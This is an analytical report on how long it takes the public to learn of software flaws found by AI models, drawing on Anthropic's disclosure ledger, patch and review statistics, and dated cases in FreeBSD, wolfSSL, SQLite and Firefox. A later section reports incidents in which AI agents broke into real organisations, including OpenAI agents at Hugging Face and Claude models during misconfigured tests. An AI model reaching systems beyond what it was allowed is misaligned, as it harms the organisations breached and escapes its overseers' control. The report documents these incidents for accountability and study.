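Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. By 22 May, maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. A study by the security company Tuskira, which Help Net Security describes, found that the median acknowledgement came within about five hours. But Anthropic was reporting roughly 25 flaws a day, while maintainers visibly fixed about one and a half.

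Google has far more staff than any volunteer project, yet it stopped taking submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws on 1 October. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* attributes this to a rise in invalid and irrelevant reports. Maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

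One response is to do more of the checking before sending reports. According to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), staff in a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This saves maintainers work, but it moves the wait to an earlier stage, when no disclosure deadline is running.

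Companies that scan their own code have coped better. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its releases to keep growing for some time. Stenberg lists 127 security fixes in one Chrome release in spring 2026, up from 30, and at least 52 from Apple, up from 20. Anthropic says companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says this was faster than its open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code.

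Lbath and colleagues found a similar divide in the share of reports that led to a fix. The share was 58 to 94 per cent for programmes that sent outside maintainers a selected set of reports, and 5 to 26 per cent for those that sent reports in bulk. The highest rate was for Google's AI system Big Sleep, where vendors had fixed 82 of 87 reported flaws. AI cannot be the whole explanation for the gap, because the 26 per cent figure is for syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel that predates LLMs. The programmes' reports also differ in age, severity and validity, so Lbath and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the reporting method alone.

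### Fixed in the component, not yet in the product

A fix to a shared component protects users only once the products that use the component include the fix. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and says it adds significantly to the life of flaws in chips and their drivers. A chip maker may have a fix that phone makers have not yet built into their systems. Each company may also have its own release cycle, and the waits add up. A fix that passes through two independent monthly cycles waits 30 days on average, even if the work itself takes no time.

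Samsung fixed one flaw from Project Zero's 2025 list on 7 October 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix got it three weeks later, on 28 October. But for 46 of the 57 flaws with fix times in 2026, Project Zero lists the date a fix first protected a user's device as unknown.

One component can also be part of many products. According to Tuskira, a flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can spread to 18 or more packages that include or adapt it. Some products never adopt the fix. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 open-source LLM projects and found that updates to a repaired package became less frequent about 100 days after its release.

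The public waits longer if the finder withholds details until the fix for a component reaches the products that use it. If the finder times publication only from the component's fix, the details may come out while many products are still vulnerable.

### Fixes that leave no trace of the AI

Some maintainers release a fix without an advisory. Of the 75 serious flaws from Anthropic's reports that had patches by 22 May, ten had no public advisory. Nothing in the changed code would link those ten fixes to Claude. Fixes to online services can leave even less of a public record. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's threat intelligence researchers say cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number.

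Most advisories give no sign of an AI's involvement either. The CVE Program published 89,749 records between January and October 2026, and Lbath and colleagues found that 2,290 of them (about 2.6 per cent) named an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. Only 43 per cent of the 2026 records name any finder, and about 6 per cent of those name an AI. Even this share is probably too low, because CVE records have no standard label for AI.

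The overall numbers suggest a larger role for AI. The number of records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while the number from third parties rose 1.6-fold. Third-party records had been growing faster since 2022, and Lbath and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that code owners have gained most from AI so far. If they are right, many of the flaws AI systems found in 2026 are already fixed and listed in the public catalogue, but outsiders can't tell which records describe them or which model found them.

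## How long did publication take in cases whose dates are known?

Some finders name the AI they used and publish dates, so outsiders can calculate the publication lag for those flaws. The largest source of dates is Anthropic's public ledger of Claude's findings, where each finding has an identifier beginning "ANT" and a short timeline. Before telling the maintainer about a flaw, the company publishes only a hash and a date. After the report, it adds severity ratings and a discovery date. It names the project only when the disclosure window closes (Anthropic, 2026), so readers can see full timelines only for flaws that have already been made public.

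In the oldest case here, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team found and reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached a release. IT Brew (2024) dates the announcement to 1 November, roughly four weeks later. Ordinary users never had a fix to install, so they did not need that time to update.

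On 22 May 2025, Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), about a flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. He had found it using only OpenAI's o3 model, without giving it any tools. The CVE record had come out two days earlier, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws. The record's description explains the bug and its repair but doesn't mention o3, so for those two days the public could learn about the flaw but not that an AI had found it. On his weblog, Simon Willison quotes Heelan as saying that he knew of no earlier public discussion of an LLM finding a flaw of that nature.

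The table adds five cases from 2026, all found with Claude. Empty cells are dates without a source.

| Flaw | Found | Reported | Fixed | First announcement | Full details | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | Early October 2024 | Early October | Same day | 1 November | 1 November | About 4 weeks |
| Linux, CVE-2025-37899 | | | By 20 May 2025 | 20 May | 22 May | |
| FreeBSD file server, CVE-2026-4747 | | 19 March 2026 | 25 March | 26 March | 7 April | At least 19 days |
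| FreeBSD takeover by a local user, CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386 | | 18 March 2026 | 20 April | | 2 June | At least 76 days |
| wolfSSL signatures, CVE-2026-5466 | 29 March 2026 | | | | 20 May | 52 days |
| wolfSSL certificates, CVE-2026-5194 | 26 March 2026 | 26 March | 8 April | 7 April | 2 June | 68 days |
| wolfSSL memory error, CVE-2026-12340 | 24 March 2026 | 26 March | 24 June | | 17 August | 146 days |

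The 52-day count for the signature flaw ends on the day Anthropic revealed it. The hashed document, reproduced in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), contains a title and severity ratings but no technical description.

### When did the AI find it?

The discovery dates are the least reliable ones in the table. For the FreeBSD file-server flaw, two public sources give a discovery date, and both are wrong. The sealed document gives 20 March, in the same minute as the hash, but Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* dates the report to FreeBSD to 19 March, so the flaw must have been found by then. FreeBSD's vulnerability database entry, *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026), gives 25 March, the day of the fix. Using that date would give a lag of 13 days instead of at least 19.

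Discovery dates often mark the day someone recorded the flaw, which makes the wait look shorter than it was. Anthropic labels the first date for the wolfSSL certificate flaw "Discovered or logged". The company logged the flaw, reported it and heard back from the maintainer on the same day. Claude may have found it earlier, since Anthropic normally checks a finding before sending it, so the 68-day wait is best read as a minimum.

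When the discovery date is unknown, the date the model became available limits how long the publication lag can have been. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, cites the company's documentation to show that staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. It adds that Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who reported the file-server flaw, confirmed by email that he had used this model. He must then have found the flaw between 24 February and 19 March, so the publication lag was between 19 and 42 days. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, so if Heelan used the released version, at most 36 days passed between his discovery of the Linux flaw and his post.

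### A fast case: the FreeBSD file server

FreeBSD is a free operating system that many servers run. The flaw had been in its network file-sharing code for 17 years and let a stranger take full control of an affected machine. Most of what the public knows about the discovery comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found the flaw and produced a working exploit, with no human help after the initial request.

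Carlini emailed FreeBSD's developers on 19 March. He told them that he had used an LLM but had confirmed the flaw himself on a fresh machine, and he attached exploits and a proposed fix. He wrote that he was about 99 per cent sure, but that the mistake looked so simple he would have expected someone to catch it years ago.

FreeBSD acknowledged the email that day. *rpcsec_gss* (markj, 2026), the public log entry, shows that a developer wrote the repair on 24 March and a colleague committed it early on 26 March. (Anthropic's ledger has 25 March, probably because of time zones.) The repair was a single check on the length of a message. FreeBSD published an advisory on 26 March.

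Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* describes how an outside security company asked Claude on the morning of 29 March to write an exploit for the newly announced FreeBSD flaw. The company had a working exploit about eight hours later, and the person in charge was away from the keyboard for much of that time. Anthropic explained its own exploit nine days later.

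Anthropic's full account came out on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview. Until then the public could not tell which model had found the FreeBSD flaw, because the advisory credited only "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The flyingpenguin post noted that the same researcher and company had published a paper in February about flaws found by what was apparently an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A reader of the advisory could easily have credited the FreeBSD flaw to that model.

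Other end dates are defensible for this case. Calif worked from the patch and the advisory, which were public seven days after the report. Carlini's original email became public on 2 June, after 75 days. The table uses 7 April because the public learned that day what the model had done as well as what the flaw was.

Part of Anthropic's account is still hard to check. A working exploit proves that the flaw is real and serious, but not how much help the model had. Calif's result does not settle this, because Calif began with an advisory that identified where to look. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

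Publication was fast because FreeBSD fixed the flaw in six days and Anthropic waited only 13 days after the fix, although its policy at the time would have allowed about 45. FreeBSD moved quickly because the flaw was serious, the report was thorough and the repair was small.

### A slow case: two reports to wolfSSL on one day

On 26 March 2026 Anthropic reported two flaws in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, to its developers, who acknowledged both the same day. One was the certificate flaw that lets an attacker pose as any website, and the other was a memory error that makes the library read past the end of a block of memory. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* records a patch for the certificate flaw after 13 days, and its *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) records one for the memory error after 90 days.

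Severity probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic now lists the certificate flaw as critical and the memory error as low severity, although Claude first rated the memory error high. The developers also had many other findings from Claude to handle. Twelve of its findings in wolfSSL appear in Anthropic's list of public CVE records.

The fix for the memory error appeared on 24 June, exactly 90 days after the report and the last day before Anthropic's deadline would have let it publish without a fix. The timing may be a coincidence or reflect wolfSSL's release schedule, but a developer who orders work by due date would produce the same result. Under the terms Anthropic has announced for 2027, the deadline for a low-severity flaw reported on 26 March would be 10 May.

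The public learned the details of the memory error 146 days after it was logged. The error was reported after 2 days and fixed 90 days later, and the finder then waited another 54 days to release them.

The details of the certificate flaw also took a long time to appear after the patch, even though Anthropic was already using the flaw as an example of what Claude could do. Carlini and colleagues mentioned it on 7 April without naming wolfSSL, saying that a critical flaw in a cryptography library had become public that morning. They published a hash of the report and promised to release the text later. Anthropic's ledger lists 8 April as the patch date, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-5194* dates the entry in the US government's vulnerability database to 9 April. The details appeared on 2 June, 55 days after the patch.

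### Half of the wait came after the fix

Four of the cases have dates for the report, the fix and the full details.

| Flaw | Days from report to fix | Days from fix to full details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD file server | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| wolfSSL certificates | 13 | 55 | 68 |
| FreeBSD takeover by a local user | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| wolfSSL memory error | 90 | 54 | 144 |
| Sum | 142 | 165 | 307 |

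About 54 per cent of the waiting time came after the software had a fix. Fixes took from 6 to 90 days, and publication followed about 50 days later in every case but one. For a typical flaw in this group, the finder's rule about publication mattered at least as much as the maintainer's speed.

However, Anthropic published its entries for three of these four cases together, at 18:00 UTC on 2 June, rather than 45 days after each patch. The 45-day dates were 9 May for the FreeBSD file server, 23 May for the wolfSSL certificates and 4 June for the other FreeBSD case, so the entries came 24 days late, 10 days late and 2 days early, respectively. The delay for the file server kept little from the public because the details had already come out in April, but the public waited ten extra days for details of the certificate flaw.

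The two FreeBSD cases also show how much repair time can vary between flaws with the same rating. Carlini reported them to the project a day apart, and the project rated both high, but one took 6 days to fix and the other 33. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the slower case, described two separate bugs that together gave an ordinary user full control. An attacker first needed an account on the machine, which made the problem less urgent than one any stranger could exploit. Carlini was also less sure of the fix. He proposed a patch for one of the bugs but warned that the subject was beyond his knowledge of the system. Outsiders who try to predict a flaw's lag from its rating alone will often be wrong.

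### Firefox: results announced as a batch

The Firefox flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found do not fit into the table because Anthropic announced them as a group. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported on 6 March that the model had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Anthropic's accompanying chart places all 22 in February. The public therefore heard of them 6 to 33 days after their discovery, by which time Mozilla had fixed most but not all of them.

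Mozilla made this speed possible by taking over much of the checking. Claude reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. While Anthropic's staff confirmed that flaw and wrote it up, Claude produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher then encouraged the staff to send everything in bulk without confirming each item, and they submitted 112 reports in all.

The Firefox announcement also shows how quickly a true statement about AI can go out of date. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts, it had turned the Firefox flaws into exploits only twice. They thought this gave defenders an advantage but doubted it would last long. By then, Anthropic's staff had had access to Mythos Preview for ten days. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced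 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment.

The March post described Opus 4.6 accurately, but it was not a guide to the best AI system in existence, because Anthropic already had a better model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before the public learned what it could do. Announcing that number of exploits did not require waiting for a software maker to fix anything, because the Firefox flaws in the experiment already had patches.

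### Break-ins: late detection and late disclosure

A researcher who asks a model to look for flaws is waiting for the answer. When an AI system breaks into a real organisation, its owner may not know that anything has happened. The public's wait then contains a component that is nearly absent for flaws found on purpose:

days until the public knows = days until someone detects the break-in + days from detection to announcement

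The public may learn of a break-in late because it was detected late or because it was announced long after detection. A deadline for announcements would shorten the wait between detection and announcement, but it could do nothing about a break-in that the developer has not noticed. Only better monitoring, by the developer or the victim, would speed up detection.

While detection is delayed, neither the developer nor the public knows what the system can do. Between detection and disclosure, the developer knows more about this than the public does.

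| Break-in | When it happened | Detected | First public | Who spoke first | Days until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign run with Claude | | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic | About 60 from detection |
| Claude models, during tests | From April 2026 | | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini | May 2026 | | September 2026 | The press | 93 to 152 |
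| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | | September 2026 | | 63 to 121 |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July | 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 3 to 5 |

The ranges cover every possible day where only the month is known. No deadline like those for software flaws governed any of these announcements.

The espionage campaign differs from the other four cases because human attackers were using Claude on purpose. Anthropic said it noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, and it published its report on 13 November. Those two months count as late disclosure in the sense used here, even though investigating and warning the victims take time. The full wait was longer, because the campaign had been running for some time before Anthropic noticed it.

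Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably been responsible. This late detection delayed the news that an AI developer's agents had carried out the attack by at least seven days. OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

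The wait to learn of Claude's breaches during tests is harder to divide into late detection and late disclosure, because the split depends on when Anthropic detected them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that badly configured tests had let the models reach real organisations, in incidents going back to April. The public learned of the earliest breach after 91 to 120 days. Almost all of that wait was late disclosure if Anthropic's staff noticed the breach at once, or late detection if they found it while looking through old test records in July.

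In the Gemini case, Google confirmed the incident in September, after a press report. The length of the wait depended on when a journalist learned of the breach, not on a schedule set by Google. A company could in principle first learn of a break-in by its own system from a reporter, so this order of events does not prove that Google withheld the news. An incident notice giving the day the company first knew would show whether it did.

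### How these cases mislead

These lags have the same bias as the averages of fix times, because a case enters the tables only once someone has published it. On 2 June, an outsider could calculate lags of 52 and 68 days for two of the wolfSSL flaws, an average of 60. By 17 August, an outsider could also include the memory error, at 146 days, which raised the average to 89.

Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview 251 days before 2 November 2026, so no flaw it found could have had a longer lag by that date. Anthropic had by then reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, so the completed timelines cover only a small and unusually quick share of the flaws.

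Newsworthy findings are also published sooner. Google presented the SQLite discovery as a first, Heelan believed that he was the first to discuss an AI finding of his kind, and Calif made a similar claim for the FreeBSD exploit. These are among the quickest cases in the collection. The difference is clearest among Anthropic's cases. Details of the file-server flaw, which helped to launch a new model, were published 13 days after the fix, while the other three took 43 to 55 days. Someone who knew only the cases in the news would conclude that the public usually finds out in about a month.

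The published cases are probably easier ones, too. Carlini and colleagues could discuss fewer than 1 per cent of their findings in April, because the rest had no complete fix. They wrote that the exploits they were free to describe were the simplest and did not fully test the model's limits. None of the flaws they had found in closed-source browsers and operating systems had yet been both patched and made public. All seven rows of the table of flaws concern open-source software, where anyone can see when a repair was made.

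The same problem affects comparisons between those who find flaws. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counted three flaws from Anthropic and three from AISLE, a security company with its own AI system, in FreeBSD's April 2026 advisories. FreeBSD patched AISLE's three on 29 April. The count is a fair summary of what FreeBSD published that month, but it is weak evidence that the two systems are equally capable, because Carlini and colleagues had said on 7 April that they were still reporting further FreeBSD flaws, and AISLE may also have had unpublished findings.

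The bias is worse for break-ins. A privately reported flaw normally gets a patch or reaches a deadline, either of which can make it public, but no such event is due for an undetected break-in. The waits of two to five months for Claude, Gemini and the Medicare portal come from incidents that people eventually noticed and made public, so they cannot be used to estimate how long other break-ins take to become public or how many there are.

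## What share of AI findings is still out of sight?

The cases above have all been published, so they can't show how much is still hidden. The fullest count that includes unpublished findings is Anthropic's dashboard of what its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed, which is roughly the number whose details outsiders could read. On these figures, 99.4 per cent of all candidates and 96 per cent of the findings reported to maintainers were out of sight.

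Neither percentage measures how many dangerous flaws remain hidden, because many candidates are duplicates, harmless bugs or mistakes. The dashboard also leaves out whatever Anthropic's partner companies have found in their own products.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds, before any triage. Some go to one of six outside security firms for triage, and Anthropic sends others straight to maintainers. The table compares November with 22 May. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and from Anthropic.

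| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Percentages are shares of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | – |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3%) | 6,376 (16.8%) | Candidates |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) | Reviewed |
| Reported after review | 467 (27.1%) | 1,862 (31.0%) | Valid |
| Reported without review | 1,129 (4.9%) | 3,225 (8.5%) | Candidates |
| Reported by either route | 1,596 (6.9%) | 5,087 (13.4%) | Candidates |
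| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 (90.9%) | 3,635 (71.5%) | Reported |
| Patched | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) | Reported |

Most candidates stop at the first step. Outside firms had reviewed about one in six by November, and Anthropic says human review limits the pace of the whole process.

The count drops sharply again after the review. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route, leaving a difference of 4,147. In May the difference was 1,259, and Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. Some of the 4,147 will never need a report, because a real bug counts as valid even if someone else has already reported it. Anthropic says it has not reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

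The ledger lists every finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. But only 193 entries were waiting to go to a maintainer in November, according to a VulnCheck count published in Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Some confirmed flaws have therefore left no public trace, unless nearly all of the 4,147 were duplicates or went out by the direct route.

### What changed between May and November

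The May dashboard, as Openwall (2026) quotes it, covered only findings by Claude Mythos Preview and reports in 281 projects. The November dashboard also covers other Claude models and includes reports in 680 projects. Some of the 14,947 candidates added between the two may therefore be findings by other models that Anthropic had not counted before.

Anthropic also changed how it counts reports. It found that many of its reported findings duplicated others it had made and stopped counting the duplicates, so its totals for reports sent, reports acknowledged and direct reports all fell between October and November. In early October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but the November total was 3,225. Maintainers had still received the uncounted reports and may have spent time on them.

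Removing duplicates raises the share of reports with a patch. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger. If Anthropic had sent all of them to maintainers and still counted them, that share would be 629/6,741, or about 9 per cent instead of 12.

The November patch rate of 12 per cent covers all severities, so it is comparable to May's 6 per cent for all reports, not to May's rate of about 14 per cent for serious flaws (75 of 530). Only about 2 per cent of the other 1,066 reports in May, or 22, had been patched. Patching sped up from about 1.5 known patches a day in spring to 3.2 a day between the two snapshots, but the number of reports grew by 21 a day between the snapshots, even after Anthropic removed the duplicates.

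### How long would the review queue take?

Of the 37,966 candidates in November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and another 3,225 had gone straight to a maintainer, which left 28,365 in the queue. If reviews began at the start of February 2026, the firms had completed about 708 a month for nine months. At that pace, they would need another 40 months, until March 2030, to clear the queue.

The starting date is a guess, but it has little effect on the estimate. Between the two snapshots, the firms reviewed 4,476 candidates in 164 days, or about 830 a month, which would shorten the wait to 34 months. Both estimates ignore new candidates, which matters more. Claude's total grew by about 91 candidates a day between May and November, while the firms reviewed about 27 a day. Even with some candidates reported directly, the queue grew from about 20,000 to more than 28,000.

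The gap may have widened since early October, when Anthropic gave rounded figures of more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November there were roughly 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews.

Duplicates, by contrast, could shorten the wait. They make up 22.5 per cent of the ledger (1,654 of 7,349 entries). If they are as common in the queue, and software can remove them without a human reviewer, about 22,000 candidates remain and the wait at 708 a month falls to 31 months. False findings don't shorten the queue this way, because someone has to examine a candidate to learn that it is false.

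An earlier estimate used the pace of reports instead of reviews. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog. He noted that other people with AI tools would probably find many of the same flaws in that time.

The 40 months measure how far checking has fallen behind finding, but they don't reliably predict when the last candidate will be reviewed. Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings to the firms first, so it may never pay for a review of the least serious ones. It could also speed up checking by hiring more reviewers or handing more of the work to maintainers, as it has begun to do.

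### How many of the candidates are real?

Anthropic's 94.2 per cent is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real. Anthropic's definition of "real" includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic cautions that the figure is only one proxy for impact and calls the number of patches a more reliable one.

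A smaller test shows how much the definition of a valid finding matters. Penetration testers, who are paid to find weaknesses in systems by attacking them, assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's OSS Scanner. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), one was invalid, 11 were real but duplicates, and 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The valid share is 99 per cent if duplicates count, as they do under the dashboard's definition, and 88 per cent if they don't.

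Maintainers can be much stricter. On 5 November the OSS Scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to Stenberg's curl project. Claude had rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium. An interim count, which Infosecurity Magazine reported, covered 34 of the reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were vulnerabilities of low severity. The final verdict is in Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

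| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have introduced the weakness it warned about. Stenberg still judged the reports high quality because 41 of the 45 identified real problems, but he complained that the scanner labelled far too many of them vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs had made up about 43 per cent of the reports curl received earlier in the year, roughly half their share here. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability.

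This largely explains how Anthropic and its critics can describe similar findings so differently. If the definition of a valid report includes bugs that a maintainer would not treat as a security problem, as many as 41 of curl's 45 reports (91 per cent) might qualify, compared with 11 per cent under curl's definition. Of the 22,000 candidates left after removing duplicates, about 20,700 would be real flaws at Anthropic's rate and about 2,400 at curl's.

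Neither rate can safely be applied to the findings still in the queue. The firms have reviewed mostly serious-looking findings, which may be valid more often than the rest, and curl is a single, heavily examined project that received almost nothing above low severity. OpenSSL's experience was better. Help Net Security quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying the reports it received from Anthropic, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

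Severity ratings also depend on the sample. In November, the outside firms also rated as high or critical 96 per cent of the findings that Claude had put in either category, compared with 62 per cent in May. Claude may have improved, but the November figure covers only reviewed findings in the ledger, all of which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Because Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, the figure probably leaves out many findings that the firms downgraded.

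Maintainers agreed with Claude's severity ratings less often. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked in September at findings that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and that Claude does not have when it rates a flaw.

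### Why so few patches?

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers had fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, and the people who repair software were overloaded. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was unconvinced. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details.

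The first reason was fair in May, but it stopped applying on 20 August, 90 days after the snapshot. By early September the dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all of them fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 26 per cent of those 1,596 reports. Silent fixes could raise the true share, but Anthropic scans for those and counts the ones it finds. The main reason is probably that maintainers are overloaded. The share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91 to 71 per cent between May and November, even though Anthropic had removed thousands of findings from its stream of reports or held them back.

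Outsiders can check the patch count against the ledger, and the two disagree. Infosecurity Magazine's report of Garrity's November analysis gives these figures:

| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share of all 37,966 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 0.6% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 4.4% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 1.1% |
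| Total | 7,349 | 19.4% |

Without the duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 remain. The 4,866 reported flaws are 92 per cent of these. The magazine gives the figure as almost 13 per cent, which is their share of all candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, so the magazine is also wrong to describe the 5,276 as validated.

On the same day, the dashboard showed 629 patches and the ledger showed 217 fixed entries. Their totals for reports nearly match (4,866 + 217 = 5,083 in the ledger and 5,087 on the dashboard), so the large difference is only in fixes. This is probably because Anthropic marks an entry as fixed only when it publishes the details, which its policy generally delays until 45 days after the patch.

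That delay cannot explain the whole difference. By 2 November, the 45 days had passed for all 421 flaws patched by early September, yet the ledger had only 217 fixed entries. If Anthropic's patch count was right, the details of at least 204 patched flaws were late or had received an exception. Between early September and 2 November, the ledger gained only 15 fixed entries, while the dashboard gained 208 patches.

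Patched flaws are the easiest to publish, because users can already protect themselves. These late entries are the easiest evidence Anthropic could release to help outsiders judge what Claude can do.

### Did Anthropic keep its deadlines?

On 9 June, less than three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity found ten unpublished entries that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline. Another 168 were due to pass it within 30 days. He suggested treating that month as a test of whether Anthropic would follow its own policy.

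According to Garrity, the ledger then had no updates until about the end of August. That month, he and Josh Bressers discussed the missing findings on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Many should have been public by then but were not appearing in the vulnerability data.

The long gap also casts doubt on some of the dates used earlier. According to Anthropic's records, it released its entries for the two FreeBSD cases and the wolfSSL certificate flaw on 2 June. But a week later, Garrity reported that the FreeBSD file-server flaw was not in the ledger and that nothing had been added since the launch. In September he warned that the release dates did not match the days when entries had actually appeared. If the details of the certificate flaw and the second FreeBSD case first came out with the update of 26 August, the public waited 153 and 161 days for them, instead of 68 and 76.

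On 16 November, Anthropic granted an extra 30 days for overdue high- and critical-severity flaws, which would end about 16 December if the notices went out immediately. The company plans to publish the reports on its dashboard after that. It did not say how many flaws were overdue or mention overdue flaws of lower severity. Any of the ten from June still unpublished by mid-December would have been reported at least 280 days earlier, more than three times the original deadline.

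The extension gives maintainers a final notice before Anthropic publishes an overdue flaw. This is sensible, because if maintainers expected Anthropic to let the deadline pass, sudden publication would expose users while nobody was working on a fix. But a deadline hurries a maintainer only if the finder is likely to enforce it, and Anthropic had let these deadlines pass for months before announcing much shorter ones.

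Slow reporting also has a downside. In September Garrity identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, about 9 per cent of the fixed entries at the time. Someone else had probably found many of those flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

### Findings that have no deadline

The OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, removes the wait for human review by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic intends it for established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. An enrolled project gets an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email, then further scans for new or missed flaws. It can pause the reports or leave.

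Help Net Security reports that these unreviewed findings have no mandatory 90-day deadline. If Anthropic later validates one through its normal process, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers. The shorter deadlines for 2027 don't apply to unreviewed findings either, and Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline does.

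In practice the maintainer decides when the public learns of these findings. Stenberg's team posted all 45 of curl's reports as public issues within days of receiving them, partly so that volunteers could help assess and fix them. The public could read the full claims before the team had decided which ones were vulnerabilities. A less open project could fix the same flaws silently, or ignore them, and outsiders would have no set date after which to ask what had happened.

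Despite curl's openness, Stenberg's results are hard to credit to any one AI model. Anthropic says the scanner uses its strongest models, including Claude Mythos, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. But Stenberg does not think the scanner states exactly which model produced a report.

### OpenAI's count for Linux

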